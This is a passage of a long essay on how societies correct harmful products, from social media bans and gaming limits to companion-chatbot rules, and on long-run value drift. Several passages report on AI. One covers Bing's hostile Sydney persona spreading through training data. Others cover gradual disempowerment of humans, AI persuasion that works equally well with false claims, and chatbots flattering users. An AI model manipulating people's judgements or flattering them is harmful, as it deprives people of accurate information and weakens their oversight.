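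The most encouraging result for the law is that the share of children who thought most of their peers used social media fell by 11 points, while actual use fell by about 4. Parents also felt less pressure to allow what other parents allowed. If social media is a collective trap, in which children stay because their peers do, these changes could make it easier for more children to leave. The changes could also reverse if children notice that most of their friends still use it.

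So far there is no measured fall in harm. Most children reported little or no change in their well-being or offline activities, and they used messaging apps and online games more often. More parents are now unaware of their children's accounts, which could make things worse, because a child hiding an account may be slower to ask for help. But three months is a short time, and an evaluation of the American pouches after three months would also have missed any benefit. The regulator plans to follow families until late 2027.

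Enforcement has become stricter. In March, eSafety (2026) announced investigations of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. In September, a new law gave eSafety more power to demand information and raised the maximum penalty to A$99 million, according to Biometric Update's *Australia expands eSafety powers, doubles penalties in platform accountability push*. 정 (2026) reports in *12세 소녀 죽음 부른 SNS 막으면 끝?* that in November the High Court heard a challenge to the age limit from campaigners and Reddit. If the age limit survives the challenge and platforms obey it, its effects could be much larger than those researchers have measured so far.

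Other countries are trying to imitate Australia before anyone knows whether such bans work. Thorbecke's *Banning kids from social media is only half a solution* counts more than two dozen of them. Britain announced plans for under-16s in June 2026, and Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) also names France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye. Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia’s Social Media Ban* reports that France's top court blocked a ban for under-15s. Zon's *Divieto social agli under 16* (2026) reports that in November Italy's government was preparing a ban for under-13s, with accounts linked to a parent's for those aged 13 to 15. Norms and laws can evidently spread between countries within a year.

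### China's limits on gaming

China has tried several times to limit how long children play online games. From 2007, games had to halve a minor's in-game rewards after three hours of play and withhold them after five. In November 2019 the government limited under-18s to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned overnight play. Since September 2021 it has allowed minors to play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, which cut the limit in an ordinary week from 10.5 hours to three.

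Zendle and colleagues (2023) tested the 2019 rule in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*. They had records of more than 7 billion hours of play from about 2.4 billion accounts. An account was 1.14 times as likely to be used for heavy play in a given week after the rule as before it.

The records didn't include players' ages, so more play by adults could have hidden a fall among minors. If minors made up a tenth of heavy players and half of them stopped, the number of heavy players would fall by only 5 per cent. The study is good evidence that the rule did not greatly change gaming in China as a whole, but weaker evidence that it had no effect on minors.

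Evidence on the stricter 2021 rule comes partly from games companies, which have a reason to appear compliant. Tencent, the largest Chinese games company, said minors accounted for 0.7 per cent of playing time on its Chinese games in September 2021, down from 6.4 per cent a year earlier. A child who logs in with a parent's account counts as an adult in such figures. Luke Wolfenden, one of the researchers on the Australian study, said Chinese teenagers had found ingenious ways around the limits.

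South Korea tried a milder rule in 2011, barring under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. The rule largely left out games on mobile devices, which then became the main way to play, and the country abandoned it ten years later.

### Changing the product

Rules on design try to make a product easier to leave rather than keep people away from it. The quickest success was in Europe. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people with points for watching videos. The European Commission opened a case within weeks, and by August TikTok had agreed to withdraw the rewards from the European Union permanently. The rewards were easier to withdraw because few people had come to rely on them and TikTok could drop them without changing its main product. The Commission's case against the main product is slower. In February 2026 the Commission made a preliminary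 finding that TikTok's endless scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke European law.

American states have mostly used the courts. Internazionale's *I divieti contro i social media funzionano?* (2026) reports that all 50 have introduced measures on children's access to social media or other platforms, but that many ran into legal obstacles. Lawsuits have achieved more. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for one user's addiction and awarded her $6 million, according to Outlook India's *Meta Agrees To Landmark $18 Billion Settlement With US States* (2026). New Mexico won $942 million in penalties from Meta and an order limiting under-18s to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day.

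In August, Meta agreed to pay nearly all the other states up to $18 billion and to change Facebook and Instagram. National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* lists the terms, which still needed a judge's approval at the time. Users under 18 would have a two-hour daily limit and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent changed the settings. Meta would hide the number of likes on their posts, offer a non-personalised feed, and give an independent auditor broad access to company information.

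Making the limit a default matters. According to an internal document at the trial, only 1.8 per cent of teenagers used Instagram's optional "Take a Break" feature. By contrast, most adults in the *Digital Addiction* experiment used time limits that researchers offered them directly. Teenagers may want limits less than those volunteers did, but many had probably never looked for the setting.

A two-hour limit will not affect most Instagram users. In a 2023 Gallup survey, American teenagers spent an average of 0.9 hours a day on Instagram, 1.5 on TikTok and 1.9 on YouTube. The limit should matter mainly for heavy users, who could move to another app, as people in the Instagram deactivation trial did. The settlement partly accounts for this by making about $5.3 billion of Meta's payment depend on TikTok and YouTube making similar payments and changes, according to *Meta agrees to pay up to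 $18B* (Ashalem de Andres and Alacaci, 2026). This gives the states a financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors, which reduces the penalty Yudkowsky expects for a company that holds back alone.

The money is a weaker deterrent. The guaranteed $12.7 billion is spread over ten years, so each year's share is less than 1 per cent of Meta's 2024 revenue. Florida refused to join the settlement and called the payouts "peanuts". Whether the settlement reduces harm will depend on the design changes, and no researcher has yet been able to measure their effect.

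### Rules for companion chatbots

Legislators have responded to AI companions while the products are still new. California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to software and should take a break. A minor who chats for half an hour every night would never see this reminder. An earlier version would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage heavy use, but legislators removed that part. The final law deals more with emergencies and deception than with what makes the products hard to stop using.

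China's rules on human-like AI services, in effect since 15 July 2026, focus more on dependence. The draft that regulators published in December 2025 required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and banned companies from designing services with the goal of replacing human contact or creating dependence. That ban addresses the main worry about AI companions, but it is hard to enforce because a company that aims for longer conversations can create dependence without intending to. 정 reports that Australia's lower house has passed a bill that would also cover chatbots that encourage emotional dependence in children.

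None of these rules has been in place long enough to evaluate properly. A useful evaluation would track users' friendships as well as the hours they spend with a companion, since people could cut those hours and still see nobody else.

### Pledges and falling use

Parents have also tried to change norms without a law. In the American campaign Wait Until 8th, parents promise not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The pledge takes effect only when at least ten families from the same school year have signed. That condition suits a collective trap, because no child has to be the first without a phone. A British campaign, Smartphone Free Childhood, had pledges covering more than 100,000 children by 2025. Families who sign probably differ from those who don't, and a count of signatures doesn't show how many keep the promise or whether their children are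 happier.

Some people are cutting down on social media anyway. A 2025 analysis in the Financial Times, based on surveys of 250,000 adults in more than 50 countries, found that time on social media peaked in 2022 and had fallen by almost 10 per cent by the end of 2024, with the largest fall among teenagers and people in their twenties. In a Pew survey, 45 per cent of American teenagers said they spent too much time on social media, up from 36 per cent in 2022, and 44 per cent said they had cut back.

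This decline began before Australia's age limit and most of the American school bans, so they can't have started it. It could be an early sign of the "antibodies" Graham describes. It could also reflect the end of the pandemic, which had kept people at home, or a move to chatbots and other products that the surveys don't count as social media.

### Whether the response is faster

The dates below are rough, particularly those for when a product became common among young people.

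| | Common among the young | First major national rule | Delay | Measured change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online games in China | about 2003 | 2007 | 4 years | no fall in heavy play after the 2019 rule |
| Smartphones in schools | about 2012 | 2018, in France | 6 years | mixed |
| Social media | about 2010 | 2025, in Australia | 15 years | none after three months |
| AI companions | about 2023 | 2026, in China | 3 years | not yet known |

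Governments are acting sooner than they did with older products. The US Surgeon General warned about social media and young people in 2023, about 13 years after it became common among them, compared with roughly 45 years for cigarettes. Governments have responded to AI companions even faster, perhaps partly because legislators who felt they had acted too late on social media didn't want to repeat the mistake.

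But a shortcut stays in the backlog of uncorrected ones until its harm falls, and harm hasn't clearly fallen for any of these products. China introduced its first gaming rule after about four years but was still tightening its limits 14 years later. If early rules are weak, a society can respond quickly and still take decades to correct the problem. Like the historical cases, the table leaves out any harmful product that nobody has responded to.

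### When the alarm is false

A fast response is an achievement only if the product does harm, and sceptics such as Christopher Ferguson think much of the concern about social media is a moral panic, meaning alarm out of proportion to the danger. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), Amy Orben describes how worries about each new medium follow a similar course. Researchers start again with each technology, and by the time they have good evidence, public attention has moved on. In the late 18th century, German critics warned of a "reading mania" for novels. In 1941 a researcher claimed that more than half of the children in a study were addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films.

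Comic books are the clearest example of a false correction. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed them for juvenile delinquency in *Seduction of the Innocent*. The US Senate held hearings, publishers adopted a strict code within months, and the number of titles fell from about 650 to 250 in two years. But nobody has shown that comics caused the delinquency, and Carol Tilley, who studied Wertham's papers, reported in 2012 that he had manipulated his evidence. Falling use alone therefore doesn't make this a correction, though it would otherwise be one of the fastest on record. The code came about 16 years after the first Superman comic, and Australia's age limit came after a similar delay, so speed alone isn't enough to distinguish a good response from a bad one.

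Television is harder to judge because the evidence is mixed. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008) compared American cities that got television in different years and found that an extra year of viewing before school raised later test scores by about 0.02 standard deviations. This counts against the fear that television would ruin children's minds. But Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019) found that Italians who grew up with access to a commercial network full of light entertainment became less civic-minded adults with weaker cognitive skills. Both results can be true because the two groups watched different programs and gave up different activities to watch them.

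Past false alarms should lower confidence in a new alarm, but by how much depends on how often harmless pastimes cause alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of every 100 new pastimes are harmful, and that people become alarmed about 80 per cent of the harmful ones and half of the others. They would then be alarmed about 24 harmful pastimes and 35 harmless ones, so only about 41 per cent of the alarms would be justified. A society that banned every pastime that caused alarm would ban most of the harmful ones, but most of its bans would be on harmless ones.

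Users' own views help to separate the two. There was no sign that most children who read comics wanted them to disappear, whereas many of the students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study would pay for everyone to leave TikTok. Ingram's *Banning teens from social media is bad and also doesn't work* quotes a government statement that two-thirds of young people in Britain's 2026 consultation agreed that under-16s should not be allowed on at least some platforms. People who answer a consultation are not a random sample, and young people can pick up a panic from adults, but the campaign against comics had no evidence of this kind.

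An ineffective restriction can also look successful for years if the problem eases for other reasons. In American government surveys, the share of people aged 12 to 17 who had a major depressive episode in the past year fell from 20.8 per cent in 2021 to 15.4 per cent in 2024. This decline came before most states had restricted phones in schools and before Meta had agreed to limit teenagers' use. If the country had banned social media for under-16s in 2021, many people would have credited the ban with the decline.

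## What short-run correction implies for long-run values

Every correction in the record so far relied on a standard of harm that hardly changed, even as habits and laws did. People thought it was bad to die young of lung cancer throughout the century in which smoking rose and fell, so those who finally acted could recognise the harm that the first victims had suffered. People also kept seeing overdoses and unpaid debts as harmful.

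Changes in values offer no such fixed point. A society can correct one only if some people still hold the values by which the change looks bad, and those values may shift along with the habit. The change won't appear on a list of failures either, because the people who would have put it there have died or changed their minds. Brazil's soap operas are a small example. They seem to have changed how many children women wanted as well as how many they had, and few Brazilians now see smaller families as a harm to correct. They may well be right, but they would probably hold this view even if the change were harmful.

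The record on products is only weak evidence about values over centuries. It shows that societies can trace a harm to its cause across decades and give up something pleasant as a result. A society that couldn't do this for cigarettes would have little hope of correcting subtler harms. But if a ban on alcohol fails, people can try a tax. A change that removes the wish to correct has to happen only once, because people would then have no motive to reverse it. If the chance of such a change were 1 per cent per decade, a century would pass without one about 90 per cent of the time, so a clean record over that period would be unsurprising. Over a thousand years, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

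### Steps that everyone approves

The parent who accepted a pleasure machine in five small steps changed their mind. A society can come to accept one through the same steps without any individual changing their mind, if each step happens as one generation replaces another.

Imagine a society where people spend five hours a day together. Everyone regards the amount they grew up with as normal. They would like a tenth less, because other people can be tiring and the alternatives keep improving, but they would call anything under half the normal amount a disaster. Each generation gets the tenth less it wants, and its children grow up regarding the lower amount as normal.

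| Generation | Hours it grew up with | Hours it chooses | Hours below which it sees disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

The seventh generation happily chooses 2.4 hours, which the first would have called a disaster. At 25 years per generation, the change takes 150 years, and a majority would never have voted against the next step. Nobody has to lie or become addicted for this to happen. No single step is to blame, since each is the same modest cut as the one before.

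In this case, slow change can happen without opposition more easily than fast change. If the steps came every five years, the seventh would arrive 30 years after the first, when many of the first generation would still be alive to object. But they would object only if they had kept the standards they grew up with. If adults adjust as readily as children do, fast change would go unopposed too. With new products, fast change is the greater danger, because companies can introduce them faster than customs adapt.

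### Where competition leads

In that example, people at least liked each step. Competition can also move a society in a direction nobody likes, because those who resist the change lose out to those who adopt it.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that past progress is a good reason to expect the evolution of genes, ideas or technology to keep producing good outcomes. He objects that only planets where life lasted have observers to look back on its success, which is the same survivor problem that affects Nazaretyan's law. He also objects that even a dependable trend can end when conditions change.

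He illustrates this with two scenarios involving "uploads", minds copied from scanned brains into computers. In one, uploads hire specialist software for arithmetic, then for language, and eventually for decisions about their own lives. Those who prefer to do their own thinking are like people who knit their own cardigans, and they lose to more efficient competitors. The result could be a rich and intricate society with nobody conscious in it. In the other scenario, the workers remain conscious, but humour, love, games and art no longer help anyone compete, so only drudgery remains, aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

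Bostrom's workers are the opposite of wireheaders, because they produce results without feeling pleasure. Selection strong enough to rid a society of wireheading might turn its members into such workers.

Bostrom thinks people today can afford their pleasures because human desires don't match what natural selection favours. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but hardly anyone does. Incomes have risen because the economy has grown faster than the population. Uploaded minds could copy themselves in days, so their population would soon outgrow any economy and push wages down to subsistence. Settling other planets wouldn't help for long, because even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light would gain resources more slowly than an unchecked population can grow.

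Play and art might survive as displays. A peacock's tail is useless except as proof that the bird is fit enough to carry it, and jokes or dancing may show something similar about people. Bostrom can't rule this out for future minds, but he is sceptical. He doesn't predict either scenario, and both depend on a technology that nobody has. He wants people to be less confident that things will turn out well by themselves.

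In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition brings about and that almost no one would have chosen. His example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than the hunter-gatherers around them, but they got more food from each piece of land, so their numbers grew and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history, and Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it. An evolutionary future isn't necessarily bad. Few people today would go back to foraging, even if the first farmers' neighbours would not have chosen farming.

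Assadi names three things that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong cooperation between many powers, or weapons and defences that let a community ignore its rivals. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least:

(1 − a) × (1 − b) × (1 − c)

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are the chances of the three, each assuming that the earlier ones have failed to appear. Assadi gives no estimates. Someone who put each at 50 per cent would have to accept at least a 12.5 per cent chance of an evolutionary future. To get that figure below 1 per cent, they would need to put each at almost 80 per cent.

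One objection is that many practices persist today that competition should have eliminated. Assadi gives the example that many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, though nuclear power is generally safer and could make them richer. He thinks this freedom from selection may be temporary. People have wealth to spare for now, and technology changes too quickly for any set of institutions to win out. If growth and invention slow, selection could eliminate such practices. Hanson expects selection to return sooner, among the digital minds he discusses in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*.

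### When culture needs people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises the concern that societies could lose a protection they have always had against destructive customs. Customs needed people to carry them, so selection between communities roughly limited how destructive a custom could become. Software can now write, recommend and discuss stories, so an idea may eventually be able to spread without benefiting its human audience, or even without reaching people at all.

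Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the posts and articles ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models would then slip into a similar character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it lasted because machines reproduce it easily, whereas older fictional characters lasted because people wanted to hear about them again.

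Kulveit and colleagues share Graham's worry about how quickly societies form "antibodies". They expect AI to produce and test new variants of a message so quickly that people have less time to learn which ones are harmful. They answer "Not necessarily" when they ask whether people would notice this and stop it.

Their reason is that the institutions people would use to respond are under pressure too. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to influence governments and public attitudes. A state that protects its citizens from manipulative AI gains power over what they read and watch, so the protection depends on the state remaining trustworthy. The state may also have less reason to remain trustworthy if it comes to depend on taxes from AI companies. Governments with large oil revenues already tend to listen less to their citizens, whose taxes they don't need.

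The tobacco example is also evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' argument, since smoking among American adults fell by more than three-quarters despite the lobbying. They could answer that tobacco companies still needed people as customers and workers, and that governments needed their votes and taxes. Their argument is about what happens when that need goes away, and past cases provide no test of it because the need has always been there.

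*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a stage that could come earlier. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If these teams are more productive than people working unaided, and their work reflects somewhat different values, the teams' values will spread through the economy while humans still appear to be in charge. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the trouble would start in culture, because people use the values they get from it to govern everything else. It says social media has already shown this by radicalising politics and shifting elections, but the only work it cites for this is from 2014, too early to have measured much of that effect.

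Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that such scenarios show a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, with feedback that worsens the slide but none that slows it. Real people form opinions about a technology, organise against it and sometimes refuse it. They may even act before it arrives, just as a rumour can bring down a healthy bank by making customers rush to withdraw their money. Jedlička expects the mere anticipation of very powerful AI to cause upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity".

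He is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider whether states, markets and culture could keep one another in check, and explain why they doubt it. His point about resistance is still good, and the alarm over teenagers' phones supports it. But people organise against what offends them now, and in the example where people gradually spend fewer hours in company, no generation had a grievance.

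### Editing what people want

Another argument applies even if AI behaves perfectly and does only what people want. Its premise is that part of human nature has so far stayed almost fixed. Genes give most people a taste for sugar, a sense of fairness and more concern for their own group than for strangers. Culture changes, but these inherited traits tend to pull it back.

New technology could let people change the part that is now fixed. Semaglutide is a mild early case. Later tools might reduce cruelty or widen people's sympathies, and many voters would support that after careful thought. A well-behaved AI would help them make such a change and then serve the altered people, who might want another. One proponent compares the arrangement to attaching a weather vane to a self-driving car and programming the car to go wherever the vane points.

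A simple model shows why the pull matters. Treat a society's values as a point in a space with many dimensions, and each alteration as a step of length 1 in a random direction. The typical distance from the starting point is then:

with no pull, after *n* steps: √n

with a pull of strength *k*, in the long run: 1 ÷ √(1 − (1 − k)²)

With no pull, the society is about 10 units from where it began after a hundred steps, and about 100 units away after ten thousand. If something removes a tenth of the accumulated distance before each step (*k* = 0.1), the society stays about 2.3 units away however many steps it takes. Even a pull of 2 per cent keeps it about 5 units away. The corrections societies have made to products are a pull of this kind, but toward whatever people value at the time, so the target moves if those values change.

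People wouldn't choose alterations at random. They might correct a handful of traits that suit modern life badly and then stop. Or they might change their values only to remove contradictions between them, and stop once none remained. The argument's proponents can't show that the process would continue, but nobody has shown what would end it.

### Whether people can think undisturbed

The AI researcher Paul Christiano would like to separate deliberation, through which people develop the values they want, from competition, which pushes them toward whatever values help them win. He imagines two rivals, Alice and Bob, who have AI systems compete on their behalf. The systems earn money and keep them safe while Alice and Bob take as long as they like to work out what they want. Once they know, they tell the systems how to use what they have gained, and neither has had to become more ruthless in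 the meantime.

Christiano acknowledges that persuasion is the weak point. People need to talk to others to think well, but others can use those conversations to manipulate them. He has no clean solution and expects the separation to be messy.

Wei Dai, who writes on the same problems, suspects that people have reasoned as well as they have only because competition forced them to. Current standards of argument came from the European Enlightenment, and other countries often adopted them because they were conquered or wanted to avoid conquest. People also hold beliefs partly to show loyalty or intelligence, so without outside pressure, he thinks, standards of reasoning could drift as fashions do.

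Christiano agrees that competition provides a check on bad thinking and finds the idea of losing it scary. But he sees little evidence that societies backslide permanently. Asked how much of the future's potential value people will lose by deliberating badly, Wei Dai said more than half. Christiano guessed about 20 per cent, half of it through mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid. Neither based his figure on data. They agree that very few people work on the problem, including the basic question of what should count as manipulation.

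### Moving the people who would object

Researchers can test one part of this dispute: how easily AI can change people's minds. Correction depends on people noticing an effect and judging it harmful, so a tool that shifts their judgements could weaken correction.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders, who could win cash bonuses, included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and world championship debaters.

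The AI systems moved people about 6 points further than the elite debaters did. After the debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have said at key moments, the gap was still about 4 points. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater. In normal use the AI made around 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under those limits. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted very closely how far people moved.

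The most troubling result for correction is that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). A company defending a harmful product, or a campaigner stirring up alarm about a harmless one, could therefore persuade people with many plausible claims, some of them false.

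The effects faded, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, participants could keep a £1 bonus or give it to Save the Children, and AI raised more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

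A single conversation is therefore a poor way to change a society's values, but repeated ones might do better. If each conversation produced a lasting shift of 1.9 points and the shifts added up, about 26 conversations in the same direction would move someone from 25 to 75 on the scale. Nobody has tested whether the shifts add up, and in ordinary life people would also hear opposing arguments. But some people already talk to a chatbot every day, and the company that builds it can decide which positions it argues for.

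The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, typically for 14 minutes. A friend or a doctor might do better against an AI than a stranger did. Opinions about policy are probably easier to change than deepest values. Even so, the result weakens the assumption that the people who judge a change are unaffected by it.

### Reasons to expect values to hold

The same ability could help people notice problems sooner. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI which packs a conversation with facts may leave people better informed, if the facts are right. A capable adviser could show people both the next step and where a series of steps leads. If the first generation in the company example had seen the whole table, it might have refused the first cut, or at least told its children why five hours had seemed worth keeping. Whether advisers work this way depends on who builds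 them and what users reward. In the experiments on flattery, people were more willing to return to a chatbot that told them they were right.

Some critics of the editing argument think it underrates people's attachment to their present goals, the same attachment that leads Tomasik's parent to refuse perfect bliss. They argue that a sensible adviser would warn against a long chain of edits. One reply is that people do edit themselves on purpose. Some dieters take a drug to want less food, and many religious people hope to change what they want. People protect some desires and try to get rid of others, and they aren't always clear about which are which.

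Competition could also penalise caution. Suppose two groups start at the same size, and one puts effort into ensuring that its descendants share its values. The careful group multiplies by 1.8 in each generation and the careless one by 2. After 20 generations, the careful group's share of the total has fallen from half to about 11 per cent, though it has kept its values perfectly. Similarly, some countries founded colonies they could not control. Some of those colonies broke away but became so powerful that they spread much of the parent country's culture.

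Cultural variety offers another kind of protection. If one society drifts, its neighbours still hold something like the old values and can say what has gone wrong. Settlers on distant planets might drift in different directions, so that most things worth having would survive somewhere. But people could probably alter themselves much faster than they could reach other stars, and Hanson thinks most of the old variety on Earth has already gone. The drifting society also has to listen to its neighbours. Hardly anyone outside Amish communities, for example, has asked the Amish about phones, though they can see what phones have done to other people's evenings.

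The last reply is that some of this change is moral learning, which nobody should want to stop. A Roman who owned slaves would have found a world without slavery strange and perhaps outrageous. So the first generation's horror at the seventh's values doesn't prove that the seventh has gone wrong.

One way to tell learning from drift is to ask why people changed. Someone may mistreat members of another group because of a false belief about them, then meet a few and realise it was wrong. Their concern for people hasn't changed, only their view of who deserves it, and their earlier self might have accepted the correction if they had known the facts. A change that comes from a drug, a sales technique or the defeat of everyone who disagreed can't be defended this way. In practice the causes mix, and any generation can describe its own changes as learning. The campaign against slavery, for example,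 relied on new information about slave ships, but also on religious revival and force.

### The price of holding values still

If drift is dangerous, people may want to fix their values in place while they still approve of them. AI may make this possible for the first time. Assadi notes that AI systems needn't age or die, can copy themselves exactly, and could return to an earlier version if their goals began to shift. A society that had such systems enforce its rules might keep those rules indefinitely. Longer human lives would also help, because values often change when one generation replaces another.

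Small groups could shut out outside influence without a government. Parents who want to do this for their children now have to vet books and websites, find like-minded families and accept that their children may struggle to get jobs. AI could write the novels, teach the lessons and monitor every message. If nobody needed to work, isolation would disadvantage the children much less. Parents would also have better reasons to isolate their children as the outside world became more manipulative. A congregation could then keep its beliefs, including false ones about geology, for centuries.

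Optimists may be wrong to expect such groups to open up once they have thought things through with a capable adviser, because many people care more about the particular beliefs that make them who they are than about being right in general. If an AI told a devout congregation that its faith was unfounded, for example, the members might stop using it and look for another.

Lock-in prevents correction as effectively as it prevents drift. If Britain had fixed its values in 1950, it would have fixed them when most men smoked and the law punished sex between men. Present errors are harder to see, but this is unlikely to be the first generation without any. Bostrom's remedy for harmful competition carries the same risk. He proposes a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, which could forbid practices that everyone dislikes but nobody can give up alone without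 losing out to competitors. If it made a mistake, though, no rival society would be doing better and no outside power could step in. Assadi warns that trying to stop competition from eroding values may be hopeless, or may increase other dangers.

Some proposals would hold less fixed. Christiano is most inclined to restrict certain binding commitments that AI would make possible, so that people can't tie themselves or their descendants to a view they have barely examined. He thinks this danger accounts for much of the value he expects people to lose through avoidable mistakes. The proponent of the weather vane comparison wonders whether to protect a few abstract features of human life and leave everything else free to change, but can't yet say which features.

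Even a modest safeguard requires someone to choose the baseline. In the company example, a rule against falling below half of the first generation's five hours would stop the slide in the seventh generation. The same rule applied to hours spent in church or at farm work would have blocked changes that most people now welcome.
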